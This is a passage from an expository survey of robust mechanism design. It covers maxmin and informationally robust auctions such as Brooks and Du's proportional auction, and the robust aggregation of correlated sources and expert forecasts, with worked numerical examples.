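The maxmin criterion can leave a seller with many equally good choices, and some of them may be dominated, as in Börgers's objection to dominant-strategy mechanisms. He and Li's random reserve is one dominated choice. Börgers and colleagues change it only when both bidders have the same value x below ¾. In that case, the original auction sells with probability 4x/3, the chance that the reserve is no higher than x. In the modified version, each bidder wins with probability 4x/3, or ½ if that is smaller, and pays x. At x = 0.3, the chance of a sale rises from 40% to 80%, which doubles revenue.

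Truth remains a dominant strategy. A bidder whose value is just above the rival's already won with probability at least 4x/3, so the change doesn't make a lower report more attractive. The new auction therefore dominates the old one. Against the worst case in which bidders have equal values half the time, it earns about 0.42 instead of 0.375. But its guarantee is still only 0.375, since Nature can avoid ties by making the two values differ by a tiny amount. Börgers and colleagues prove that every random reserve is dominated in this way and that no fixed reserve is.

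Kambhampati (2026), *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, goes further than removing dominated mechanisms. Its strictest criterion, proper robustness, in effect compares two mechanisms first by their lowest revenue across all combinations of bidders' values, then by their second-lowest, and so on. The criterion uses no marginal distribution of values. In single-object auctions, it selects rules that always sell to a bidder with the highest value and that break ties below the highest possible bid with equal chances.

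In the two-bidder example, both the average-price rule and the posted prices of 2 and then 1 guarantee 1.5. From lowest to highest, the average-price rule earns 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2 in the four possible cases, and the posted prices earn 1, 1, 2 and 2. The worst outcomes are equal, but the second-worst is higher under the average-price rule. No other rule does as well when outcomes are compared in this order. The two mixed cases earn the same amount because a coin toss decides between two low bidders. If one of them had a better chance of winning, the seller would have to charge that bidder less when their value is high.

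The mechanism with the best guarantee isn't always efficient. In Kambhampati's model of a firm that sells a public good, this mechanism rarely provides the good to a large group unless nearly everyone values it highly.

In 2022, Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan proposed another tie-breaker, for someone choosing what information to reveal to others. Among the policies with the best worst case, that person picks the one that does best under their own best guess about the world. This tie-breaker doesn't help in the two-bidder example, because every dominant-strategy rule that guarantees 1.5 earns exactly 1.5 at every correlation. The expected revenue of any dominant-strategy rule is a straight line in r. For a rule that guarantees 1.5, that line is at least 1.5 everywhere and at most 1.5 at r = 0, so it must be flat.

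Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, raise the more basic objection that running a worst-case mechanism can produce data that rule out the worst case. They call a mechanism stable if it is optimal under some distribution consistent with the data it generates. The average-price rule collects both bidders' values, so in time it reveals r. Among mechanisms that never make a bidder lose money, the rule is stable if r is zero or positive, because none of them earns more than 1.5. If r is −0.5, the rule is not stable, because a fixed price of 2 would earn 1.75. That price reveals how often neither bidder is willing to pay 2, which is enough to work out r and confirm that the price is optimal.

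Brooks and Du still defend the cautious rule because they think of a mechanism as a long-lived institution that should keep working as circumstances change. A seller who switched to the price of 2 at r = −0.5 would earn only 1.25 if the correlation later rose to 0.5, while the average-price rule would still earn 1.5.

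## The best guarantee when bidders' information is unknown

In the auctions so far, bidders knew their own values, but companies bidding for an oil field must each estimate its value using only their own test wells. Economists call this a common value because the field is worth roughly the same to all of them.

Dominant strategies don't help with such values, and ex post rules also fail if the seller doesn't know what kind of information the bidders have. Brooks and Du point out that such a seller can implement an outcome ex post only if the outcome doesn't depend on private information. The seller therefore has to use a rule under which the best bid depends on the bidders' beliefs, and look for one that does reasonably well whatever those beliefs are.

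Suppose the seller knows how likely each possible value is but nothing about the information structure. The bidders may know the value exactly or know nothing. They may have results from noisy tests, correlated in any way, and one bidder may have seen another's results. The seller also can't tell which equilibrium they will play. Unlike in Chung and Ely's worst case, the bidders' beliefs come from a common prior.

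### Guarantee and potential

Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, define two quantities. The guarantee G(M) of a mechanism M is the designer's lowest expected payoff over all information structures and equilibria. The potential P(I) of an information structure I is the designer's highest expected payoff over all mechanisms and equilibria. They consider only mechanisms with participation security, meaning that each agent has an action that never leads to a loss, whatever the true state and the other agents' actions. In most auctions, bidding zero is such an action.

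No guarantee can exceed any potential. Any mechanism M with finitely many actions and any information structure I with finitely many signals form a game that has an equilibrium. The designer's payoff in that equilibrium is at least G(M), the lowest payoff M ever gives, and at most P(I), the highest payoff any mechanism can give the designer under I. So G(M) ≤ P(I).

If G(M) = P(I), then M and I form a saddle point, so M has the highest guarantee and I has the lowest potential. The guarantee is based on the worst equilibrium and the potential on the best, so the result at a saddle point doesn't depend on how the equilibrium is selected.

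### One test for every information structure

Computing a guarantee seems to require a search through every conceivable kind of information. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris found a way around this, which Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *Informationally Robust Optimal Auction Design*, apply to auctions. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of the value and the bidders' actions that meets two conditions:

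- Consistency: the value has the distribution that the seller knows it to have.
- Obedience: if a mediator who knows the value drew the actions from this distribution and privately recommended to each bidder their own action, every bidder would do best to follow the recommendation.

These distributions are exactly the outcomes that can arise in some equilibrium under some information structure. Suppose we take any equilibrium and tell each bidder only the action they were going to choose. If a bidder could now gain by switching to another action, they could have gained by making the same switch with their original information, which equilibrium rules out. Conversely, recommendations drawn from any of these distributions are themselves an information structure, and following them is an equilibrium.

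Revenue and both conditions are linear in the probabilities. The guarantee of a given auction is therefore the solution of a linear program.

Suppose the object is worth 0 or 1 to both bidders, with equal chance, so the expected surplus is 0.5. The seller posts a price p, and a coin toss decides if both want to buy. The worst recommendation is "don't buy" as often as bidders will obey it, which means making the expected value after hearing it exactly p. Nature gives this advice whenever the value is 0, and with probability p/(1 − p) when it is 1. The seller then earns

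½ × p × (1 − 2p)/(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.293, where it equals 0.086. Bergemann and colleagues give 0.1716 for this guarantee, twice as much, apparently because they leave out the one-half chance that the value is 1.

The second-price auction does worse still. If one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, neither can gain by changing their bid, whatever they know, and the seller earns nothing.

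### Bad for one auction, good for another

Information that lowers the seller's revenue in one auction may raise it in another. In the first-price auction's worst case for this object, each bidder independently gets good news with probability 0.293, and the object is worth 1 if at least one of them does. A bidder without good news still expects a value of 0.293. But winning with a low bid suggests that the rival had no good news either, which would make the object worthless. Because of this effect, called the winner's curse, the bidder bids zero. A bidder with good news knows the rival will probably bid zero and therefore bids little. The first-price auction's expected revenue is 0.086, the probability that both bidders get good news.

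A fixed price of 0.293 earns more than three times as much with the same information. Both bidders always accept it, so neither learns anything from winning. A seller who knew the information structure could earn the full 0.5 by asking the bidders for their news and, if either reports good news, selling to one of them at random for 1. So this information structure has the highest possible potential.

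Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2020), in *Countering the winner's curse*, study the general version, in which the common value equals the highest of several independent signals. They show that a seller who knows this should often make the bidder with the highest signal less likely to win. Winning then becomes good news about the others' signals, so bidders will pay more.

### The worst information for a value of 0 or 1

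For the same object, Bergemann and colleagues found the information structure with the lowest potential. In an equivalent form that Brooks and Du use, each bidder sees a signal x of at least 0, drawn independently from the exponential distribution with density e^(−x). Given both signals, the expected value of the object is

a·e^(x₁ + x₂), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

The average must be 0.5, so a ≈ 0.069. The object is then certain to be worth 1 when the signals sum to 2.674 or more.

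Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer's extension of Myerson's virtual value gives an upper bound on the seller's revenue. The amount subtracted from a bidder's expected value is (1 − F)/f times the rate at which that value rises with the bidder's own signal. For these signals, (1 − F)/f is always 1.

- Below a sum of 2.674, the expected value is an exponential, which rises at a rate equal to itself. The deduction cancels the whole value, so the virtual value is 0.
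- Above 2.674, the expected value stays at 1, so there is no deduction and the virtual value is 1.

Expected revenue is therefore at most the probability that the signals add up to 2.674 or more, which is e^(−2.674) × (1 + 2.674) = 0.2534. A fixed price of 0.2534 achieves this bound. A bidder with a signal of 0 expects the object to be worth exactly this price, so everyone always accepts. The potential is 0.2534, about half of the surplus.

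Bergemann and colleagues looked for this structure by trying to make the seller as indifferent as possible among auctions, because if one auction did much better than the rest, Nature could probably choose information that reduced its advantage. Here the seller is indifferent about which bidder wins and, below 2.674, about whether a sale takes place.

Because of this indifference, the worst information doesn't identify the auction with the best guarantee. The fixed price of 0.2534 is optimal against that information but guarantees only 0.084.

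### A rule that earns 0.2534 whatever the bidders know

In the auction that Bergemann and colleagues constructed, each bidder demands a share of the object between 0 and 1. If the object is indivisible, a share is a probability of winning it. The seller fills the demands in random order until the object runs out. If the demands are 0.8 and 0.6, the first bidder gets 0.8 or 0.4 depending on the order, for an average of 0.6, and the second gets 0.4 on average. Each bidder's payment rises exponentially with their own demand, and it also depends on the rival's demand when the two total more than 1. Bergemann and colleagues say the payment rule is hard to interpret.

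Brooks and Du later found an easier rule with the same guarantee, the proportional auction. Each bidder names any number of at least 0. Let Y be the sum of the two bids. The seller sells with probability Y/2.674, or for certain once Y reaches 2.674, and each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to their bid. The total expected payment, also divided in proportion to the bids, is

0.1206 × (e^Y − 1 − Y)/Y up to Y = 2.674, and 0.627 − 0.373/Y above it.

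| Sum of bids | Probability of a sale | Total expected payment | Price if the object sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.087 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.265 | 0.35 |
| 2.674 | 1 | 0.488 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.59 |

For example, with bids of 1.5 and 0.5, the first bidder wins with probability 0.56 and the second with probability 0.19, and the winner pays 0.35.

The proof that this earns at least 0.2534 uses only one fact about equilibrium, which is that no bidder gains by raising their bid slightly. Call the gain from doing so, per unit of bid, the value times the rise in the chance of winning, minus the rise in the expected payment. In equilibrium it averages zero or less for each bidder. Adding both bidders' gains to the seller's revenue therefore can't raise the average, so revenue is at least the average of

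total payment + bidder 1's gain + bidder 2's gain.

The payment formula puts a lower bound on this sum for every pair of bids. If the value is 1, the sum is always 0.627. If the value is 0, it is −0.121 when the bids add up to 2.674 or less, and at least 0.253 when they add up to more. Each value has probability one half, so expected revenue is at least ½ × 0.627 − ½ × 0.121 = 0.253. This bound does not depend on what the bidders know.

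| What the bidders know | Fixed price of 0.2534 | Proportional auction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the even odds | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Their own signals in the worst case | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| The exact value | 0.127 | 0.314 |
| Shared news: the value is surely 1 (33% of the time), or its expected value is just under 0.2534 | 0.084 | 0.253 |

The first row shows how much revenue the seller gives up by being cautious. If the seller knew the bidders had no information, a price of 0.5 would collect the whole surplus, twice what the proportional auction earns.

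In the last two rows, the bidders sometimes know that the value is 1, and each then wants to outbid the other without end. The seller therefore has to set a maximum bid, and the figures assume a very high one. Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, prove that versions with finitely many bids come arbitrarily close to the full guarantee.

Unlike the average-price rule, this rule still works when the assumptions about the value are slightly wrong. If the high value is really 0.99, the same calculation gives a guarantee of 0.250. If the chance of a high value is really 40% instead of 50%, the guarantee is still at least 0.178.

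### Two linear programs

Brooks and Du generalize this example's method to auctions, public goods and trade. Their procedure first gives each agent the actions 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to k. An agent who chooses 0 can't lose money.

1. Of all the obedience conditions, keep only those against moving up one rung. This leaves Nature more freedom, so the designer's lowest payoff can only fall.
2. Add the agents' gains from moving up one rung to the designer's payoff. The weights on these gains are a matter of units, since relabelling the actions can make them all equal.
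3. For each state of the world, find the combination of actions where this total is lowest. The average of these lowest totals over the states is a lower bound on the guarantee.
4. Choose the mechanism that makes this bound as high as possible.

For potentials, the signals sit on the same ladder. The program requires only that no type gains by posing as the next lower one and that the lowest type is willing to take part. Adding these constraints to the designer's payoff gives a generalised virtual value for each outcome. The designer picks the outcome with the highest virtual value for every combination of signals, and Nature chooses the probabilities to minimise the result. This gives an upper bound on the lowest potential.

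Both problems are linear programs that a computer can solve for a given k, and the highest guarantee and the lowest potential lie between their two values. Brooks and Du have since proved that restricting mechanisms to the ladder doesn't matter in the limit. They take any mechanism and any pattern of profitable-looking deviations, and build a new mechanism in which each rung is the random mixture of old actions produced by applying the deviations once more to the rung below. Agents can choose only among these mixtures, and moving up a rung has the same effect as the old deviations, so the lower bound can't fall. As k grows, the values of the two programs therefore converge to the highest guarantee and the lowest potential.

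The two limits can still differ, and Brooks and Du call this difference a duality gap. They prove that no gap exists when a seller maximises revenue from one or several goods, even if bidders' values depend on each other's information.

The same method gives a discouraging result for trade between one seller and one buyer. Suppose the good is worth either 0 or h to the seller, with equal probability, and g more than that to the buyer, so everybody knows that trade creates a gain of g. If h is at least 2g, then under some information structures almost no trade occurs in any mechanism that balances its budget. In George Akerlof's market for lemons, where only the seller knows the quality, the low-quality goods still change hands. McAfee and Reny's broker, who knows exactly how the two sides' information is correlated, would secure trade every time.

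### More values and more bidders

Brooks and Du (2021) solve the common-value problem for any number of bidders and nearly any distribution of values. The best rule is always a proportional auction, in which the total sold and the total payment depend only on the sum of the bids. In the worst case, the bidders have independent exponential signals, the expected value depends only on the sum of the signals, and each bidder bids their own signal. With two bidders and a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee is at least 56% of the expected value. The closest real auctions Brooks and Du found are the voucher auctions that privatised Soviet state assets in the 1990s.

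The guarantee approaches the whole surplus as the number of bidders grows. When the value is 0 or 1, the total surplus is 0.5, and the formula guarantees 0.187 with one bidder, 0.253 with two, 0.378 with ten and 0.460 with a hundred. Unlike Cremer and McLean's seller, this seller doesn't need to know anything about the bidders' beliefs.

Du (2016), in *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, had already proved the limiting result with a simpler rule. Each bidder demands a share and makes a payment that depends only on that demand and rises exponentially with it. If two bidders demand 0.8 and 0.6, the lower bidder gets half of 0.6, or 0.3, and the higher bidder gets 0.3 plus the difference between the demands, or 0.5. For two bidders and a value of 0 or 1, this rule guarantees 0.240, about 95% of the maximum. Du also shows that first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions and posted prices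 can't approach the full surplus in this way.

The first-price auction's guarantee for this object rises from 0.086 with two bidders to 0.141 with ten, but never reaches 0.154. Still, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved in 2019 that no other auction in a class including second-price and all-pay auctions, and mixtures of them, has a higher guarantee. Under the information that is worst for the first-price auction, all these formats yield the same revenue, so none of them can guarantee more. This gives a seller who wants a familiar auction a reason to prefer first-price to second-price rules, even though second-price auctions have dominant strategies when values are private.

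### Why the worst signals are independent

Brooks and Du derive the independence of the worst signals, rather than assume it, from the fact that payments can be as large as the seller likes. In the program for the lowest potential, each payment by each bidder at each combination of signals has a net effect on the seller's bound, after counting incentives. If that effect were positive, the seller could raise the bound by charging the bidder an enormous amount, and if it were negative, by paying the bidder an enormous amount. Either payment would be a Cremer-McLean side bet. The net effect is zero everywhere only if the signals' joint density is e^(−x₁ − x₂), which makes the signals independent.

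The seller can use any dependence between bidders' signals to set up side bets, so the signals are independent in the worst case for her. An auction designed for independent signals therefore has to earn its revenue in ways that don't require her to know a correlation. This may explain why the independent model has served economists well.

### The case for using a worst case

Brooks and Du give a broader reason for studying the hardest environment. They want optimal mechanisms that are simple enough for people to play as intended and portable, meaning they still work when bidders' information differs from what the designer assumed.

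Rich information often helps the seller because it makes side bets possible. Less information doesn't always hurt the seller, since bidders who know nothing will pay the expected value. The hardest information for the seller is in between. Each bidder learns how strongly to object to what the seller wants, and can pretend to object a little more strongly than they do. Such information can be ordered, like values in the independent model, and the bids in an auction built for it can be ordered the same way. Searching for information with a low potential therefore tends to produce simple structures. Searching for auctions with a high guarantee produces ones that work under many kinds of information, and at a saddle point the designer gets both simplicity and this portability.

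Myerson's card experiment fits this view, because the one run that was hard for the seller also led to a lasting theory. But it is only one case, and the argument explains why the method might find good designs but doesn't prove that it will. In an August 2026 lecture, Brooks said that the profession is "still struggling to justify maxmin as a design criterion", although the assumption has been productive.

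### Objections and replies

One weakness Brooks and Du acknowledge in their approach is that the worst case may be irrelevant. Suppose one mechanism always earns 1, while another earns 2 except under one bizarre information structure, where it earns 0. The first has the better guarantee, but most designers would want the second. Brooks and Du reply that the designer should look at the worst case before trusting the answer. For common values, the worst case has independent signals and a value that rises with their average, which seems reasonable enough. A designer who finds the worst case unreasonable can exclude it. For instance, when the seller must always sell, bidders in the worst case could work out the exact value by pooling their signals, and a cap on what they jointly know would rule this out.

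For taxes or voting, the government can compel people to take part. The worst case is then that people know nothing, and the designer can do no better than pick whatever looks best in advance. The theory is useful in these settings only if it assumes that people have some minimum level of information.

Participation security can also be too demanding. Suppose a public good costs 1 and has the same value to each of two people, almost always 0.8 and otherwise 0. Each person's safe action must cost them nothing, so if one person plays safe, anything the other contributes must cover the whole cost of 1 for a good worth at most 0.8 to them. Every participation-secure mechanism therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody pays, and the highest guarantee is zero. Yet a designer who knew the information structure, whatever it was, could produce the good whenever the two people's combined signals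 put its expected value at 0.5 or more, and charge each person half the cost. As the chance of a zero value shrinks, this scheme generates close to the full surplus of 0.6. Brooks and Du do not solve this problem and hope that somebody will find a weaker condition.

The best rules also randomise who gets the good. If it is indivisible, this requires a lottery with carefully calculated odds, which may be hard to run credibly. The problem disappears if the seller can divide the good, as with wheat or company shares. Otherwise the seller can choose the familiar format with the highest guarantee, which is again the first-price auction.

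Brooks and Du take complexity most seriously. Ordering the actions makes a mechanism easier to analyse, but bidders might still find it hard to play. The guarantee requires less than full equilibrium reasoning, since it holds as long as no bidder overlooks a small profitable increase in their bid. Still, a bidder in the proportional auction has to learn how the odds of winning and the price change with the sum of the bids, and nobody has a theory of which auctions people learn to play quickly. Without one, calling a mechanism portable assumes that people will reach an equilibrium in each new environment.

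A seller could also ask at least three bidders to report the information structure, then run the best auction for the structure most of them report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone telling the same lie, as when the seller asks both bidders for r. Bergemann and colleagues prefer their own rule because it does well in every equilibrium.

### Why private values are still missing

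The theory produces independent signals, but not the independent private values of Myerson's model, a gap that Brooks and Du acknowledge. Bidders in Myerson's model know their own values exactly, but when Nature is free to choose the information, it normally leaves them uncertain about those values.

The two-bidder example at r = 0 shows why. If both bidders know their values, the seller can earn 1.5. Suppose instead that each has only a blurred estimate of their own value, which lies between 1 and 1.65 and is at least w with probability 1/w. The average is still 1.5, and the two estimates are independent. Every estimate below 1.65 has a virtual value of 0, and a bidder has the top estimate with probability 0.61. Revenue is therefore at most 1.65 times the probability that at least one bidder has the top estimate, or 1.39, so the seller earns less here when the bidders are less sure of their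 own values.

In some settings the worst case is even further from private values. *Information-Robust Optimal Auctions* (2022) describes a related model in which Nature makes the bidders' values perfectly correlated, so the common value is a result of the model rather than an assumption.

One way to close the gap is to require that each bidder know at least their own value, which is enough in the two-bidder example. The average-price rule, with a cent off for winners who report 2, makes honesty strictly best for every bidder who knows their value. It therefore earns almost 1.5 in every equilibrium, at every correlation, and whatever else the bidders have learned. Independent private values also have a potential of 1.5, so they are a worst case. Independence isn't the worst case for every distribution. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two bidders have the same value half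 the time in He and Li's worst case.

Brooks and Du have begun building a general theory for bidders who have at least some minimum level of information. Each action or signal on the ladder becomes a sequence of the things bidders certainly know, and the incentive conditions that matter are those against lengthening or shortening the sequence by one entry. They don't yet know whether this will lead to useful auctions.

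## Combining several sources whose correlation is unknown

Unknown correlation is a problem even when nobody has a reason to lie. A doctor who sees two symptoms, or an investor who reads two forecasts, may know how reliable each source is but not how the two are related. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2026), de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin study a decision maker who knows how often each source gives each signal in each state of the world, and who wants the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff over all correlation structures.

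### Two symptoms and one treatment

In their example, a health agency decides which patients should get a new Covid treatment. Half of the patients have Covid and half have flu. The treatment gives a Covid patient a benefit of 30 and a flu patient a loss of 20 from side effects. Among Covid patients, 90% cough and 50% have a fever. Among flu patients, 50% cough and 90% have a fever. No study has recorded both symptoms in the same patients.

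If the agency treats everyone who coughs, it gains ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient on average. If it treats everyone without a fever, it gains ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. Each rule uses only one symptom, so the correlation between the two doesn't affect these figures.

The agency could also use both symptoms and treat anyone who coughs or has no fever. This rule treats everyone the cough rule does, plus the patients who have neither symptom. Let x be the share of Covid patients with neither symptom and y the share of flu patients with neither, where each can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The combined rule gains 8.5 + 15x − 10y. That is 8.75 if the symptoms are independent within each disease, but only 7.5 in the worst case, so the cough rule has the better guarantee, at 8.5.

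No other rule guarantees more than 8.5, because the symptoms could be correlated as follows.

| Symptoms | Share of Covid patients | Share of flu patients | Contribution to the average gain if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 50% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Cough and fever | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| Fever, no cough | 10% | 50% | −3.5 |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An agency that knew this table would treat exactly the patients who cough. The absence of a fever is strong evidence of Covid, but in this table every patient without a fever also coughs, so the agency already treats them. Coughing patients with a fever are equally likely to have either disease, and treating them is still better than not treating them. Knowing whether a patient has a fever therefore never changes the decision.

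The same thing happens in every problem with two states and two actions. Any rule can be described by two numbers, the share of Covid patients it treats and the share of flu patients it treats. The cough rule gives (0.9, 0.5) and the fever rule gives (0.5, 0.1). The agency can reach any weighted average of such points by choosing between rules at random. de Oliveira and colleagues show that there is always a correlation under which a decision maker who sees every source can reach only these averages. The gain is 15 times the first number minus 10 times the second, so an average of two points can't have a higher gain than the better of the two. The best single source therefore has the highest guarantee. If one source is strictly best and every signal can occur in both states, any rule that also uses another source guarantees less.

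Knowing why the sources are correlated doesn't help the decision maker. For instance, two doctors may differ only in how they read the same test results, but de Oliveira and colleagues point out that shared data can produce any possible correlation. Knowing the exact correlation within a group of sources does help, because the decision maker can then treat the group as one source.

### More actions and more states

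Suppose there is also a flu treatment, which gives a flu patient a benefit of 30 and a Covid patient a loss of 20, and a patient can receive both treatments. If the agency uses only one symptom for both decisions, it guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. If it instead bases the Covid treatment on cough and the flu treatment on fever, it guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17. This is the most it can guarantee, since the correlation in the table is the worst one for both decisions at once.

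The source that is best on its own can be useless when others are available. Suppose 72% of Covid patients and 28% of flu patients have a headache. Headache alone guarantees 8 for each treatment, so its total of 16 beats the 15 from cough or fever alone. But cough is better than headache for one treatment and fever is better for the other, so the agency should ignore headaches.

The rule that guarantees 17 gives nothing to patients with neither symptom, although both treatments together are worth 10 whichever disease a patient has. This doesn't lower the guarantee because no such patients exist in the worst case. Giving them both treatments keeps the guarantee at 17 and does better whenever they do exist.

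With two states, any decision can be broken into steps, as in this example. Suppose the agency must choose one of three treatments: a conservative one worth 0 to everyone, an intermediate one worth 30 to Covid patients and −20 to flu patients, and an aggressive one worth 50 and −50. Moving from conservative to intermediate changes the payoffs by 30 and −20, and cough is the better guide to this step. Moving from intermediate to aggressive changes them by 20 and −30, and fever is the better guide. The agency starts at conservative and moves up one step if the patient coughs and one step if the patient has no fever. This guarantees an expected payoff of 12, with 8.5 from the first step and 3.5 from the second, while either symptom alone guarantees 10.

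With n actions there are n − 1 such steps, so the decision maker never needs more than n − 1 sources. de Oliveira and colleagues also show that some rule with the highest guarantee always stays within the range of what the sources recommend separately. A decision maker who believes the sources are independent may choose an action outside that range. For example, two symptoms that each justify the intermediate treatment could together justify the aggressive one.

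With three or more states, combining sources can guarantee more than using the best one alone, even for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose acting has probability-weighted payoffs of 1 in states A and C and −0.9 in state B, and not acting gives 0. One source reveals only whether the state is C, and the other only whether it is A. With either source alone, acting is the best choice after every signal, and the expected payoff is 1.1. Together the sources reveal the state exactly and raise the expected payoff to 2, whatever their correlation, because neither ever makes an error. If the decision maker saw only what each source recommends, both recommendations would always be to act, and the expected payoff would again be 1.1. With two states, seeing only recommendations never lowers the guaranteed payoff.

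With any number of states, the decision maker should split the problem into parts whose combined payoff never exceeds the original's, and use the best source for each part. The highest payoff the decision maker can guarantee is the largest total across all such splits. The decision problem again limits how many sources are needed. The graph of the best achievable payoff as a function of the decision maker's beliefs consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and the decision maker needs at most as many sources as there are corners at beliefs that leave some doubt about the state.

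### When the sources report only probabilities

People often hear a forecast without learning what it was based on or how reliable the forecaster is. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) studies how to combine several experts' probabilities for an event when only those probabilities are known. The loss from a forecast is its squared error, so saying 80% before an event that happens gives a loss of 0.04. Regret is the expected loss beyond that of a person who sees all the experts' evidence and knows how that evidence was generated. Always saying 50% keeps regret at or below 0.25.

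Without further assumptions, no rule does better. Suppose two experts each see the toss of a different fair coin, and the event happens if one coin lands heads and the other tails. Each expert can only say 50%, while someone who saw both coins would be certain. Better results are possible when something is known about the experts.

| Assumption about the experts | Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
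| None | Always say 50% | 0.25, the best possible |
| One of two knows everything the other knows | Average the forecasts | 0.0625 |
| Same | Weight each forecast x by 1/(x(1 − x)), or by its square root if the two are far apart | 0.0225, the best possible |
| Two experts, independent given the outcome | Combine by Bayes' rule, using the average forecast as the prior | 0.0260 |

In the independent case, the correct way to combine forecasts is known except for the prior, the probability before any expert had evidence. One rule uses the average forecast as the prior, so if two experts say 60% and 80%, it assumes a prior of 70% and arrives at 72%. Arieli and colleagues reduced this rule's regret to 0.0250 with a small adjustment and proved that no rule gets below 0.0225. According to *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), later work has reached 0.0226.

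With many independent experts, the best possible regret rises back towards 0.25. Suppose three quarters of a thousand experts say 75% and the rest say 25%. We would expect this pattern if the prior was 50% and the event will happen, but also if the prior was 70%, the experts' evidence is distributed differently, and the event will not happen. Someone who knew the prior could tell these cases apart and be almost certain of the outcome. Adding experts informs that person further but doesn't help someone who doesn't know the prior.

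*Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures* (Levy and Razin, 2020) assumes that the listener knows the prior and can limit the correlation, so that the probability of any combination of signals is between 1/a and a times what it would be under independence. The listener can then compute the odds as if the forecasts were independent, and the true odds differ from these by a factor of at most a². If two forecasters both say 75% and the prior is 50%, independence gives odds of 9 to 1. With a = 1.5, the odds lie between 4 to 1 and about 20 to 1, so the probability is between 80% and 95%.

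A fixed limit on correlation matters less as forecasts accumulate, so a limit that looks cautious for two sources can amount to ignoring correlation for twenty. If twenty forecasters say 60%, assuming independence gives odds of about 3,300 to 1, and even the most cautious listener with a = 1.5 is more than 99.9% sure. But if they all read the same report, the right answer is 60%. Levy and Razin use this effect to explain how rating agencies that considered several correlation scenarios could still rate complex mortgage securities almost as if defaults were independent.

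Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study forecasts of a number, such as next year's economic growth. They measure a rule by how much it improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence could achieve. They assume projective substitutes, which roughly means that each expert's evidence is worth less the more of the others' evidence is already known. This rules out cases like the two coins. With k experts, picking one at random guarantees 1/k of the improvement. Averaging the forecasts guarantees about 1.87/k when k is large, and 71% with two experts. If the prior is known, moving the average away from it by a fixed factor guarantees about 2.6/k, or 76% with two experts. Each figure for two experts is the best that any rule with the same knowledge of the prior can guarantee.

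### Copies or independent sources

The advice to use one source is hardest to accept when the others might independently confirm it. Suppose two sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If both sources answer yes, the chance that yes is correct is 75% if they are copies of each other and 90% if they are independent.

A bet that wins 1 if the answer is yes and loses 4 if it is no is worth taking only if the probability of yes is above 80%. Betting whenever both sources say yes gains 0.156 on average if the sources are independent and loses 0.125 if they are copies. The rule with the best guarantee ignores one source, so it never bets and earns 0. Someone who thinks independence is more than 44% likely would expect to earn more by betting whenever both sources say yes. As long as copying is possible, the guarantee doesn't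 depend on how likely it is.

The loss from ignoring sources grows with their number. If eleven independent sources are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 96.6% of the time. If all eleven are copies, the majority is right 75% of the time. A majority vote does at least as well as a single source in both cases, but it can do worse if exactly six sources err together. That can happen 46% of the time without making any source less accurate, and the majority would then be right only 54% of the time. Someone who rules out such patterns has good reason to use a majority vote.

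de Oliveira and colleagues describe a related result from 2025 by Arieli, Babichenko and two co-authors. When the individual sources are symmetric, following one source chosen at random has the highest guarantee, and also the lowest worst-case regret compared with someone who knows the correlation. Regret takes into account what the decision maker gives up by ignoring the other sources, so the case for a single source doesn't rest only on the maxmin criterion.

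Neyman and Roughgarden analyse the same uncertainty for forecasts of a number. Two forecasters start from a known prior, and each receives a piece of news. If they receive the same news, the right forecast is the one they both give. If the two pieces are independent and both count, the right forecast adds both changes to the prior. For example, if both forecasters raise a 3% growth forecast to 4%, the right forecast is 4% in the first case and 5% in the second. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that different rules achieve.

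| Rule | Same news | Independent news |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one forecaster | 100% | 50% |
| Average the two | 100% | 75% |
| Average, then move a third further from the prior | 89% | 89% |
| Add the two changes | 0% | 100% |

Here averaging is never worse than following one forecaster, and it recovers half of what that forecaster misses. This is consistent with the result for symptoms because choosing a number involves far more than two actions, and the listener doesn't know how accurate each forecaster is. A forecaster with half of the relevant news is less reliable than one with all of it. No fixed multiple of the average achieves more than 89% in both cases. With ten forecasters, the limit is 33%.

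*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) lets the listener ask experts to predict each other's forecasts, which can reveal whether they have the same news or independent news. In the growth example, a forecaster with the same news will predict that the other also says 4%, while one with independent news will predict 3%.

Asking one expert to predict another's report also works when their evidence partly overlaps. Suppose three experts are forecasting the sum of four numbers. Each sees one private number, and all three see a common number. The private numbers are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, and the common number is 0.8. Each number has a prior mean of zero, so each expert reports the sum of the two numbers they see, giving 1.3, 0.6 and 1.8. The first expert predicts that the second will report 0.8, which is the common number. The listener subtracts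 0.8 from each report to find the private numbers, then adds all four numbers to get the correct total, 2.1.

Frongillo and colleagues study a general model of this kind, in which the target is a sum of independent pieces of evidence and each piece may reach any subset of the n experts. They prove that n well-chosen questions recover everything. With d < n questions, the best rule loses a share 1 − d/n of the possible improvement in the worst case. Payments based on squared error make honest answers an equilibrium, but the experts have to know how their evidence overlaps, which the listener doesn't know.

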